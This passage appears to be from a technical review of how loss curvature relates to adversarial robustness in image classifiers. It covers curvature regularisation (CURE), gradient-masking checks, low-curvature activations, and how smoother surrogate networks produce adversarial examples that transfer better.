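The theorem also describes the quadratic approximation rather than the classifier. In the logistic example, both bounds equal 2.70, but the decision boundary is only 1.15 away. The certificate computed from the eigenvalue at the data point gave the same false distance.

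*Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) avoids this problem by using first derivatives over the whole neighbourhood. It defines local flatness as the largest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the input gradient anywhere within the L-infinity budget. Multiplying this number by the budget gives a valid upper limit on how much any attack within the budget can raise the loss. Curvature limits how much the gradient can grow between the image and the edge of the neighbourhood. A short gradient at the image and low curvature nearby therefore keep the loss increase small together, but neither is enough on its own.

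### Curvature before and after adversarial training

To test whether robust networks have lower curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. To separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training, they fine-tuned the networks instead of training them adversarially from scratch.

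After fine-tuning, the large eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, were much smaller on both datasets. In plotted slices, the decision boundaries were also flatter and further from the images.

Lower curvature should also make simple attacks nearly as effective as complicated ones, because the gradient at the original image stays accurate over a larger distance. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 fit this prediction. DeepFool, which also generated the adversarial examples for fine-tuning, is an iterative attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary.

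| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, twenty steps of PGD reduced accuracy by 37.8 points more than a single step did. Afterwards the difference was 4.1 points.

The cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction rises from 0.43 to 0.90, which brings the two bounds closer together. With a curvature of 10 and the other values from the earlier example, the upper bound falls from 0.41 to 0.37, just above the lower bound of 0.36. The change in alignment alone would have made the network slightly easier to fool, so it can't explain the gain in robustness.

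Curvature and vulnerability both fall after adversarial training, but this comparison doesn't establish whether one causes the other or whether the training changes both through something else, such as the gradient's length.

### Why adversarial training lowers curvature

Zhang and colleagues offer a derivation of why adversarial training flattens the loss. They split the adversarial loss into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the worst perturbation causes:

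$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;=\; L(x) + \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x)\right].$$

They then assume that the training image $x$ is a local minimum of the input loss. The gradient is zero there, so the Taylor expansion of the bracket starts at second order and gives $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu$ plus terms of order $\varepsilon^3$. Minimising the adversarial loss therefore also penalises the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget. In their measurements, networks trained with larger budgets had lower average eigenvalues.

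The assumption of a local minimum is hard to defend. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, which doesn't make the input gradient zero at each image. The logistic classifier's loss has no local minimum at any input, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. In the logistic example, a step of 0.25 towards the boundary raises the loss by 0.017. The gradient accounts for 0.010 of this and the curvature at the starting point for only 0.005.

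In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found the same mistake in a recent robustness certificate. The certificate used a measure of flatness in a network's last layer and assumed that the first-order term vanishes for every example at a minimum of the average loss. His counterexample has three training points at $x = 1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The three loss gradients average to zero, but none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's limit.

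Opazo also tested five trained ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images. He perturbed the features in the last hidden layer instead of the pixels, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a perturbation 0.1% as long as the feature vector, the certificate's first-order term was typically 10.6 times its second-order term. At 1%, the two were about equal. He then used curvature alone to compute a distance within which the loss should rise by at most 0.10, but the loss rose by more than that for 24.43% of network-image pairs.

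The argument about adversarial training survives without the assumption, in a weaker form. An attacker can always take a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $u$ or $-u$, whichever doesn't go against the gradient. Under the quadratic approximation, and with $\nu$ not negative, this gives

$$\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon\|g\|_2 + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu.$$

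Adversarial training can therefore reach a low loss only if the curvature term is small, regardless of the gradient. But reducing the gradient's norm can also lower the loss.

The two terms on the right are equal when $\varepsilon$ is twice the gradient's length divided by the curvature. In the standard CIFAR-100 network that Srinivas and colleagues measured, the average ratio of Hessian norm to gradient length was 271, so the terms are equal at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.007. At an L2 budget of 0.05, the curvature term would be nearly seven times the gradient term if the quadratic approximation still held there. Curvature may well outweigh the gradient term, then, at the budgets used in adversarial training. In the same measurements, adversarial training lowered both the Hessian norm and the gradient's length, as one would expect from a penalty on both.

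### Are networks too linear?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue almost the opposite, because their robust networks have a more linear loss than the vulnerable ones.

The older argument is that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score, even without curvature. In a linear classifier, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each pixel contributes only 0.005, but together they change the score by 3.92.

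Both arguments can be right because they concern different terms of the expansion. The older one explains why the first-order term can be large in high dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, for a given first-order term, upward curvature makes a classifier less robust. Making a network less linear would improve robustness only if the loss curved downwards in the directions an attacker uses, or if the nonlinearity also made the gradient smaller.

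### Penalising curvature directly

If low curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust, then lowering it without any adversarial examples should have a similar effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method called CURE, for curvature regularisation. CURE adds the following penalty to the training loss:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}.$$

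This is the squared change in the gradient over a step of length $h$. They began with a penalty on the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which can be estimated by averaging over random directions. They instead used one step in the direction of the fast gradient sign method, because only a few directions have high curvature and the gradient tends to lie close to them. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the squared eigenvalues also fell during training, although the penalty covered only this one direction at each image.

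They fine-tuned normally trained networks with the penalty for 20 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD. PGD used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 steps on CIFAR-10, and a budget of 12/255 and 10 steps on SVHN. WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers, so the training set-ups aren't identical.

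| Dataset and network | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

CURE reached 83% to 90% of the accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from higher-order effects that a quadratic approximation leaves out, or from a poor choice of $h$ and the penalty's weight. CURE needs only two backward passes for each training step, while a strong attack needs about ten.

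On the 0-to-255 scale, the penalty's step $h$ was at most 1.5 in L2 length on CIFAR-10, while changing all 3,072 values by 8 moves an image by 443. The penalty therefore controlled the gradient over about a three-hundredth of the distance an attacker could cover, yet the network became robust over much more of it. Low curvature near an image doesn't guarantee robustness farther away, as the logistic example shows. Apparently the trained networks were also flat beyond the tiny region around each image that the penalty covered.

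This is better evidence for a causal effect than the fine-tuning experiment, because CURE never trains on the loss at a perturbed image. The direction $z$ doesn't fully explain the gain in robustness either, since earlier work had found that training on examples from the one-step attack doesn't make networks robust. But CURE clearly changed more than curvature, because accuracy on unaltered images fell by 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10. Smaller gradients could account for part of the gain.

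### Gradient masking

A network can also seem robust because its gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. If the loss surface is very rough, the gradient at an image poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. If the surface is almost perfectly flat, the gradient may be too small for the attack to use. In both cases, PGD can fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

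A curvature penalty discourages gradient masking caused by a rough loss surface, but it could encourage masking caused by a flat one. As the example with rescaled logits showed, a network can lower its curvature by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this reason.

They therefore attacked the WideResNet again, using more PGD steps. Accuracy was 41.1% with both 40 and 100 steps, compared with 41.4% with 20. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss from its values at randomly displaced inputs, without computing a gradient. If the gradients were misleading, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed. Instead, accuracy under SPSA was higher, at 44.5%. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks had similar success on all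 but a few.

AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, provides a stronger check. It combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of the CURE WideResNet from 41.4% to 38.5% and that of a CURE ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.7%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell by a similar amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

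Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left the CURE WideResNet with an accuracy of 47.7% when run alone. The attacks that use gradients were more effective, whereas gradient masking would have made them less effective. Other defences fell much further below their published accuracy under AutoAttack, including one that dropped from 68.7% to 36.5%. CURE's robustness is therefore real, although the original figures were about three points too high.

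### Does the curvature matter, or the gradient?

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that earlier methods that penalised large input gradients may also have lowered the Hessian norm as a side effect. Their own gradient penalty did lower it. A curvature penalty can also reduce input gradients, so the fairest test compares the two penalties in the same set-up.

Mustafa and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2020 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Their penalty has a gradient term and a Hessian term, and setting the Hessian term's weight to zero gives an existing gradient penalty. Both terms apply to differences between logits instead of the loss. Scaling up the logits makes these differences steeper and more curved, so a network can't lower the penalty just by becoming more confident.

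For each image and each wrong class, Mustafa and colleagues find the most curved direction by gradient ascent, then adjust the weights to reduce the curvature along it. They tested the networks with two versions of PGD, each with 50 steps and 10 random starting points, and used the lower of the two accuracies. On MNIST, the gradient penalty, the combined penalty and adversarial training did about equally well up to a perturbation size of 4.0, beyond which the combined penalty did better than the gradient penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined penalty was also better than the gradient penalty, but worse than adversarial training up to 4.0. The Hessian term helped on both datasets, but they call their results preliminary, and both datasets are much easier than CIFAR-10.

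Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 for dataset distillation. They trained a network on the real data with a penalty much like CURE's, generated synthetic images from that network, and then trained a new ResNet-18 on only the synthetic images. The last step included no curvature penalty, so any robustness had to come from the images.

The motivation is a bound on the average loss under attack. For a class $k$ and an L2 budget $\rho$, the quadratic approximation gives

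$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(x+\delta)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_k[L(x)] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 + \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}_k[\lambda_1(x)],$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the synthetic images they add a term for how far each image's features lie from the class average. They then drop the gradient term, on the grounds that the loss is convex and the gradient is small near its minimum. This is close to the assumption that Zhang and colleagues make, and Opazo's objection applies here as well.

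They also tried penalising the gradient instead. The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images, then accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. For the gradient penalty, it gives results for the penalty strength that had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Synthetic images per class | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% / 12.1% | 18.8% / 13.3% | 37.5% / 15.8% |
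| 10 | 42.4% / 5.0% | 40.3% / 16.9% | 57.9% / 19.7% |
| 50 | 80.2% / 12.9% | 76.5% / 35.6% | 80.9% / 42.5% |

The curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy under attack in every row, but partly because it also gave higher accuracy on unaltered images. With 10 synthetic images per class, accuracy under attack was 34% of accuracy on unaltered images for the curvature penalty and 42% for the gradient penalty. The curvature penalty had the higher ratio only with 50 images per class, at 53% against 47%.

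Some of the paper's other results should be read with caution. With 100 images per class, the network trained with the curvature penalty was 64.8% accurate under AutoAttack but only 57.5% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The paper also reports a CIFAR-10 network that was 46.9% accurate under PGD but only 31.0% accurate on unaltered images. With 10 images per class on ImageNette, an older distillation method without a curvature penalty was 33.7% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with the 19.7% in the table, though on a different kind of network.

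The two comparisons suggest that penalising curvature improves robustness beyond what a gradient penalty achieves. But neither used a large budget on a difficult dataset or matched the networks for gradient length or confidence.

### Activation functions with low curvature

The curvature of a network also depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared activation functions by their largest second derivative. For a two-layer network with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and activation $\sigma$, the input Hessian of the output is

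$$w_1^\top \,\mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma''(w_1 x)\odot w_2\right) w_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the weights stay the same, a smaller $\sigma''$ means a smaller Hessian. The weights of a trained network needn't stay the same, so Singla and colleagues also measured the largest input eigenvalue in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. It was indeed larger for activation functions with more curvature.

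The experiments used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 200 passes through CIFAR-10. The table lists accuracies under PGD. The smooth activation functions appear in order of decreasing curvature, and ReLU, which has a kink, is included for comparison. The last column gives the test accuracy of an earlier version of each network, chosen using separate validation images.

| Activation | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best version |
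|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 45.06 points with LiSHT to 7.24 with SiLU. Nearly all of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy at the end of training varied by only about two points, and the best version with ReLU beat the best version with any smooth function. Low curvature therefore reduced overfitting but did not make the networks much more robust on new images.

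The effect at the end of training was larger on CIFAR-100, where SiLU reached 24.29% and ReLU 18.81%. But early stopping removed the difference, with 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU. Low-curvature activations seem to prevent the decline late in adversarial training, and early stopping does the same.

Singla and colleagues also varied curvature within one family of functions, $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, whose largest second derivative is $\beta/2$. Test accuracy under attack rose with curvature, from 45.24% when the largest second derivative was 0.25 to 50.63% when it was 5. This goes against a simple rule that lower curvature makes a classifier more robust.

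Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much wider range of second derivatives. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three families of activation functions, including the one above. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose until the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, then fell. The peak was in the same range for both datasets, for a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, and for three versions of adversarial training. Singla and colleagues had stopped at 5, so their rising trend fits the rising part of this curve.

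Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once because adversarial training takes so much computation, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain. They argue that the range exists because a network with too little activation curvature can't represent complex enough functions, while one with too much ends up in a sharper minimum. But they measured sharpness with the weight Hessian, so they don't show how input curvature changes across the range.

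An activation function's largest second derivative doesn't determine robustness by itself. LiSHT and $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)$ both have a largest second derivative of 2, but in experiments by Singla and colleagues, test accuracy under attack was 47.21% with LiSHT and 49.92% with $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(4x)$.

These results can be reconciled with CURE, which starts from an ordinary network with very high curvature, so the theorem allows a large gain from reducing it. The activation experiments start from adversarial training, which has already removed most of the curvature. Reducing it further can help only a little, and may do more harm than good by making the network less flexible.

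### What has recent work added?

Much of the later research concerns how flat the loss is with respect to the weights, not the input. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the loss on adversarial examples changes when the weights change. Versions of adversarial training that gave more robust networks also tended to give flatter minima, and flatness fell as networks began to overfit. This is a correlation, and it concerns the weight Hessian rather than the input Hessian.

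*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects curvature in the input to curvature in the weights, and links both to the stability of attributions, which score how much each pixel influenced the network's output. Many attributions use the input gradient, so a small change to the image can alter them even if the predicted label stays the same. The paper proposes lowering both kinds of curvature through the ordinary dynamics of training. In its experiments, explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower.

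Low input curvature benefits attributions more directly than labels, because gradient-based attributions are computed from the gradient, which low curvature keeps stable. A label changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, and the distance to that boundary also depends on the loss gap and the gradient's length. A decisive experiment on labels would vary input curvature while keeping those two quantities fixed, then measure accuracy under AutoAttack, but none of the 2026 papers discussed here reports one. Their results make it less likely that robustness keeps improving as curvature falls, but they don't show how much of the benefit of CURE and adversarial training comes from lower curvature itself.

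## What have experiments found about smoothness and transfer?

Smoother surrogates usually produce adversarial examples that transfer better. Gradient agreement between the surrogate and the target predicts transfer more strongly than smoothness does, but smoothness adds more to the prediction as the perturbation budget grows. Most of the measurements come from one research group, whose training methods nearly always changed smoothness and gradient agreement at the same time.

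### Noisy gradients and complex loss surfaces

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suspected that a trained network's input gradient is noisy, meaning that it fluctuates between neighbouring inputs. The noise would be specific to the surrogate, so an attacker who follows the gradient would move the image partly in directions that don't affect the target.

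To test this, they averaged the surrogate's gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. They measured the cosine between this average and the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. For both pairs of networks they tried, the averaged gradient agreed with the target's better than the surrogate's original gradient did, and the agreement grew with the number of copies.

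They also split one network's gradient at a single image into its averaged part and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled that network. A small step along the averaged part also fooled a second network, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

The added noise had a standard deviation of 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the main attacks used an L-infinity budget of 15. Noise of that size has about the same L2 length as the largest perturbation the budget allows. The experiment therefore tests roughness over the distance of a real attack, which is much longer than the distance the Hessian eigenvalue describes.

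Averaging also raised transfer rates. With the same number of gradient computations per image, examples made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a ResNet-152 50.1% of the time without averaging and 80.6% with it. But averaging hardly helped when the surrogate was LeNet, whose rate against a 20-layer ResNet rose only from 30.8% to 31.7%. LeNet is a small network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a steady gradient helps little if the surrogate hasn't learned the classes well.

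These results don't separate smoothness from gradient similarity, because averaging made the gradient both steadier and more similar to the target's. The asymmetry of transfer is a better argument that similarity isn't enough. Examples made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while examples made on the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The difference could come from how smooth each surrogate is, but it could also come from how easily each target is fooled.

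According to Zhang and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues found in 2019 that transfer rises with gradient alignment and falls with surrogate complexity. Complexity here means how variable the loss surface is, which depends on the number of local optima where an attack could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother model should have fewer and wider optima near an image, so smoothness and low complexity would be two aspects of the same property.

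A surface's curvature can decrease without reducing its number of optima. A ripple $A\sin(kx)$ on an otherwise flat surface has a curvature of up to $Ak^2$. Halving $A$ halves the curvature and makes the surface less variable, but the number of optima stays the same.

### A little adversarial training helps

Demontis and colleagues had studied the two factors separately. To measure the joint effect of both, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned pre-trained ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette. They used three random seeds for each setting and tested the adversarial examples on four target models per dataset, whose architectures differed from the surrogate's.

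In one of their main results, Zhang and colleagues found that as the adversarial training budget grew, the transfer rate first rose above that of standard surrogates and then fell. The budgets ran from 0.01 to 1 in L2 length on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had reported this pattern in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues call it "little robustness".

In the main comparison on ImageNette, with an attack budget of 8/255, attacks crafted on adversarially trained surrogates fooled the four target models between 52.1% and 68.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% to 42.7% for attacks crafted on standard surrogates.

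On CIFAR-10, the effect of adversarial training depended on the target. At 4/255, it raised the transfer rate against a VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it against a DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. The surrogates were the same for both targets, so their smoothness alone can't explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall in transfer as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. In their measurements, the average eigenvalue dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, since the models were already very smooth. Gradient similarity kept declining as the training budget grew. On their account, transfer improves while the gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of similarity, and declines once it no longer does.

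One measurement of gradient similarity supports the first half of this account. The average cosine between the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 0.141. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.01, it was 0.139, so mild adversarial training barely reduced similarity.

The second half is less certain, because any benefit that levels off, combined with any harm that keeps growing, will produce a peak somewhere. Other properties of the surrogate that change steadily with the training budget could have the same effect as gradient similarity.

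### Does a shift in the training data reduce similarity?

Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a surrogate's gradients less like the target's because it shifts the distribution of the training data. In their account, adversarial examples can lie off the low-dimensional manifold of natural images, and a larger perturbation budget in training allows more such examples. The surrogate then learns from a different distribution than the target, so the two models' gradients diverge.

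To test the idea more broadly, they trained surrogates with four kinds of data augmentation, which also changes the training distribution:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match.
- Cutout masks part of an image.
- Label smoothing, as before, lowers the target probability of the true label.

Each method was tested at five strengths. All four reduced gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, and the reduction generally grew with strength. Cutout, which leaves the labels unchanged, reduced similarity the least on CIFAR-10 and left it close to the baseline on ImageNette. The three methods that change the labels reduced it much more. With the standard VGG-16 as the target, the cosine similarity fell from 0.141 to 0.103 for Cutout, 0.047 for label smoothing, 0.036 for CutMix and 0.035 for Mixup.

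The table gives untargeted transfer rates against a VGG-16 at 8/255, for the weakest and then the strongest setting of each method.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Cutout | 71.9% / 53.1% | 28.3% / 25.1% |
| Mixup | 49.1% / 27.6% | 20.7% / 11.5% |
| CutMix | 37.6% / 15.7% | 16.5% / 8.9% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% / 46.8% | 13.2% / 9.1% |

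Lower accuracy doesn't explain these losses. The CIFAR-10 surrogate trained with the strongest CutMix had higher test accuracy than the standard surrogate (95.9% versus 94.4%), but its adversarial examples transferred worst.

Label smoothing is the most informative case for the eigenvalue because it sharply reduced transfer even though it also lowered the average eigenvalue. A smaller eigenvalue therefore isn't enough to make a good surrogate. Part of the drop in the eigenvalue may come from the way confidence affects it. The other three methods mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher, so some of the transfer lost there could come from roughness as well as from lower similarity. On ImageNette, they had no consistent effect on smoothness.

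The results fit the distribution-shift hypothesis, but that hypothesis is hard to refute. It holds that similarity is likely to fall if the two distributions are far enough apart, and Zhang and colleagues use augmentation strength to approximate that distance. Strengths aren't comparable across augmentation methods, so the experiment can't show whether equal shifts reduce similarity equally.

A stronger test is to train the target on the shifted data too. If the shift is the problem, a surrogate trained the same way should agree with this target better than a standard surrogate does. Matching the training made a large difference for Mixup, where the cosine similarity with a Mixup-trained VGG-16 was 0.160 for a Mixup surrogate and 0.038 for a standard one. For CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing, it raised the cosine similarity by less than 0.01.

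The standard surrogate transferred better to the Mixup target than the Mixup surrogate did, with an untargeted rate of 69.3% compared with 54.4%, even though the Mixup surrogate had about four times the cosine similarity to the target. This comparison assumes that both measurements used the same strength of Mixup. Similarly, the cosine similarity between a standard surrogate and a label-smoothed VGG-16 was only 0.014, about the same as between two random directions, but the transfer rate was 72.3%.

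Gradient similarity at the original image can therefore predict transfer poorly when the target's training varies, possibly because PGD recomputes the gradient as the input moves. Two models' gradients may align better further along the path than at the original image, where both models have a low loss.

### Gradient penalties and sharpness-aware minimisation

Zhang and colleagues also trained surrogates with four penalties that leave the data unchanged. Two are the input-gradient and Jacobian penalties already described, and the other two act on the weights. Explicit gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

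All four penalties generally lowered the average eigenvalue. The input penalties lowered it more than the weight penalties did, especially on CIFAR-10, and with less variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues kept every network's accuracy above 90%, so that none would transfer badly just because it was a poor classifier.

The table again uses VGG-16 as the target. The cosines are for CIFAR-10, and the remaining columns give untargeted transfer rates.

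| Surrogate training | Cosine with the target | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5% | 87.1% | 33.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
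| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 76.6% |

The first two rows come closest to testing smoothness alone. The input-gradient penalty made the surrogate much smoother and left the cosine almost unchanged, and transfer on CIFAR-10 rose by 13 points at 4/255 and by 22 points at 8/255. This is good evidence that transfer depends on more than similarity at the original image. However, the penalty also changes the gradient's length and may change the surrogate's confidence, so the gain may not come from the change in curvature.

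The input penalties did not always beat SAM, as they would if smoothness alone determined transfer. On CIFAR-10, across every combination of four targets and three attack budgets, SAM beat the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and all 12 targeted ones. It beat the Jacobian penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons but only 7 of 12 targeted ones. On ImageNette, the Jacobian penalty beat SAM in all 24 comparisons, and the input-gradient penalty beat SAM in 21.

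SAM's advantage on CIFAR-10 is consistent with its higher gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues also compared surrogates that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Only SAM produced gradients that were more similar to those of every other kind of network than a standard network's gradients were. They suggest that a network trained with SAM behaves like an average over many possible networks, but call this interpretation intuitive and speculative.

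The reversal on ImageNette shows that the importance of each factor can vary. The setups for the two datasets differ in image size, surrogate architecture and whether the surrogate was trained from scratch. Because all three changed together, the results can't show which one makes smoothness more valuable.

Surrogates trained with both SAM and an input penalty generally worked best. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was similar when AutoAttack replaced PGD. Against VGG-16 at 4/255, the attack success rate was 30.1% with standard surrogates, 53.1% with the Jacobian penalty, 53.4% with SAM, and 57.2% with SAM and the Jacobian penalty together.

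SAM was also associated with better transfer from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Adversarial examples made on a standard transformer fooled six ImageNet targets between 23.8% and 50.0% of the time. Those made on a version trained with SAM did better against every target, with rates between 40.5% and 75.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard version's weakness to the data augmentation in its training. But the standard version was also pre-trained on a large dataset and the SAM version was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM, augmentation or smoothness.

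### Correlations across surrogates

To measure the two factors together, Zhang and colleagues computed correlations across their surrogates, separately for each target and attack budget. They then fitted linear regressions to predict the transfer rate from smoothness and similarity. $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in transfer that a regression accounts for. The table gives the lowest and highest values over four targets and three attack budgets.

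| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of smoothness with transfer | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Correlation of gradient similarity with transfer | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| $R^2$ for both factors together | 0.77 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.85 |

Smoothness has a positive sign in the regressions, so they must use a reversed version of the eigenvalue in which larger means smoother. A smaller raw eigenvalue means a smoother model, so a positive correlation with it would mean that rougher surrogates transfer better, which contradicts the paper's other results. Negative eigenvalues can't explain the sign, since the paper reports absolute values.

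Zhang and colleagues don't say how they reversed the eigenvalue. Negating it would change only the sign of the correlation and leave $R^2$ the same, but taking the reciprocal or the negative logarithm would change the size of both. The eigenvalue drops steeply and then levels off as adversarial training gets stronger, so its relation to transfer is unlikely to be linear. The choice of scale could therefore make smoothness look like a better or worse predictor of transfer.

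The published numbers also reveal how smoothness and similarity relate to each other. Let $r_s$ and $r_g$ be their correlations with transfer, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. For a regression with two predictors,

$$R^2 = \frac{r_s^2 + r_g^2 - 2\,r_s\,r_g\,\rho}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With a ResNet-50 target at 4/255, $r_s = 0.540$, $r_g = 0.912$ and $R^2 = 0.909$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.30$. At 16/255, the values are 0.753, 0.759 and 0.879, which also give $\rho \approx 0.30$. The two results should match, since neither smoothness nor similarity depends on the attack budget. The equation has a second solution, but it differs between the budgets, so it can't be right. Across all eight targets, $\rho$ ranges from about 0.09 to 0.42.

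Smoother surrogates were, if anything, slightly more similar to the target. The trade-off between smoothness and similarity that Zhang and colleagues describe appears with stronger adversarial training or label smoothing, but it doesn't hold generally across their surrogates. SAM and the Jacobian penalty improved both smoothness and similarity.

### The role of the perturbation budget

As the attack budget grew, transfer generally became more correlated with smoothness and less correlated with similarity. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42 at 4/255 to 0.70 at 16/255, while the correlation with similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59. Zhang and colleagues had expected this pattern, since over a longer step, similarity at the original image is useful only if the surrogate's gradient stays steady.

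Squaring the correlation with similarity gives the $R^2$ for similarity alone. Subtracting this from the joint $R^2$ shows how much smoothness adds.

| Target | Similarity alone, 4/255 | Added by smoothness, 4/255 | Similarity alone, 16/255 | Added by smoothness, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
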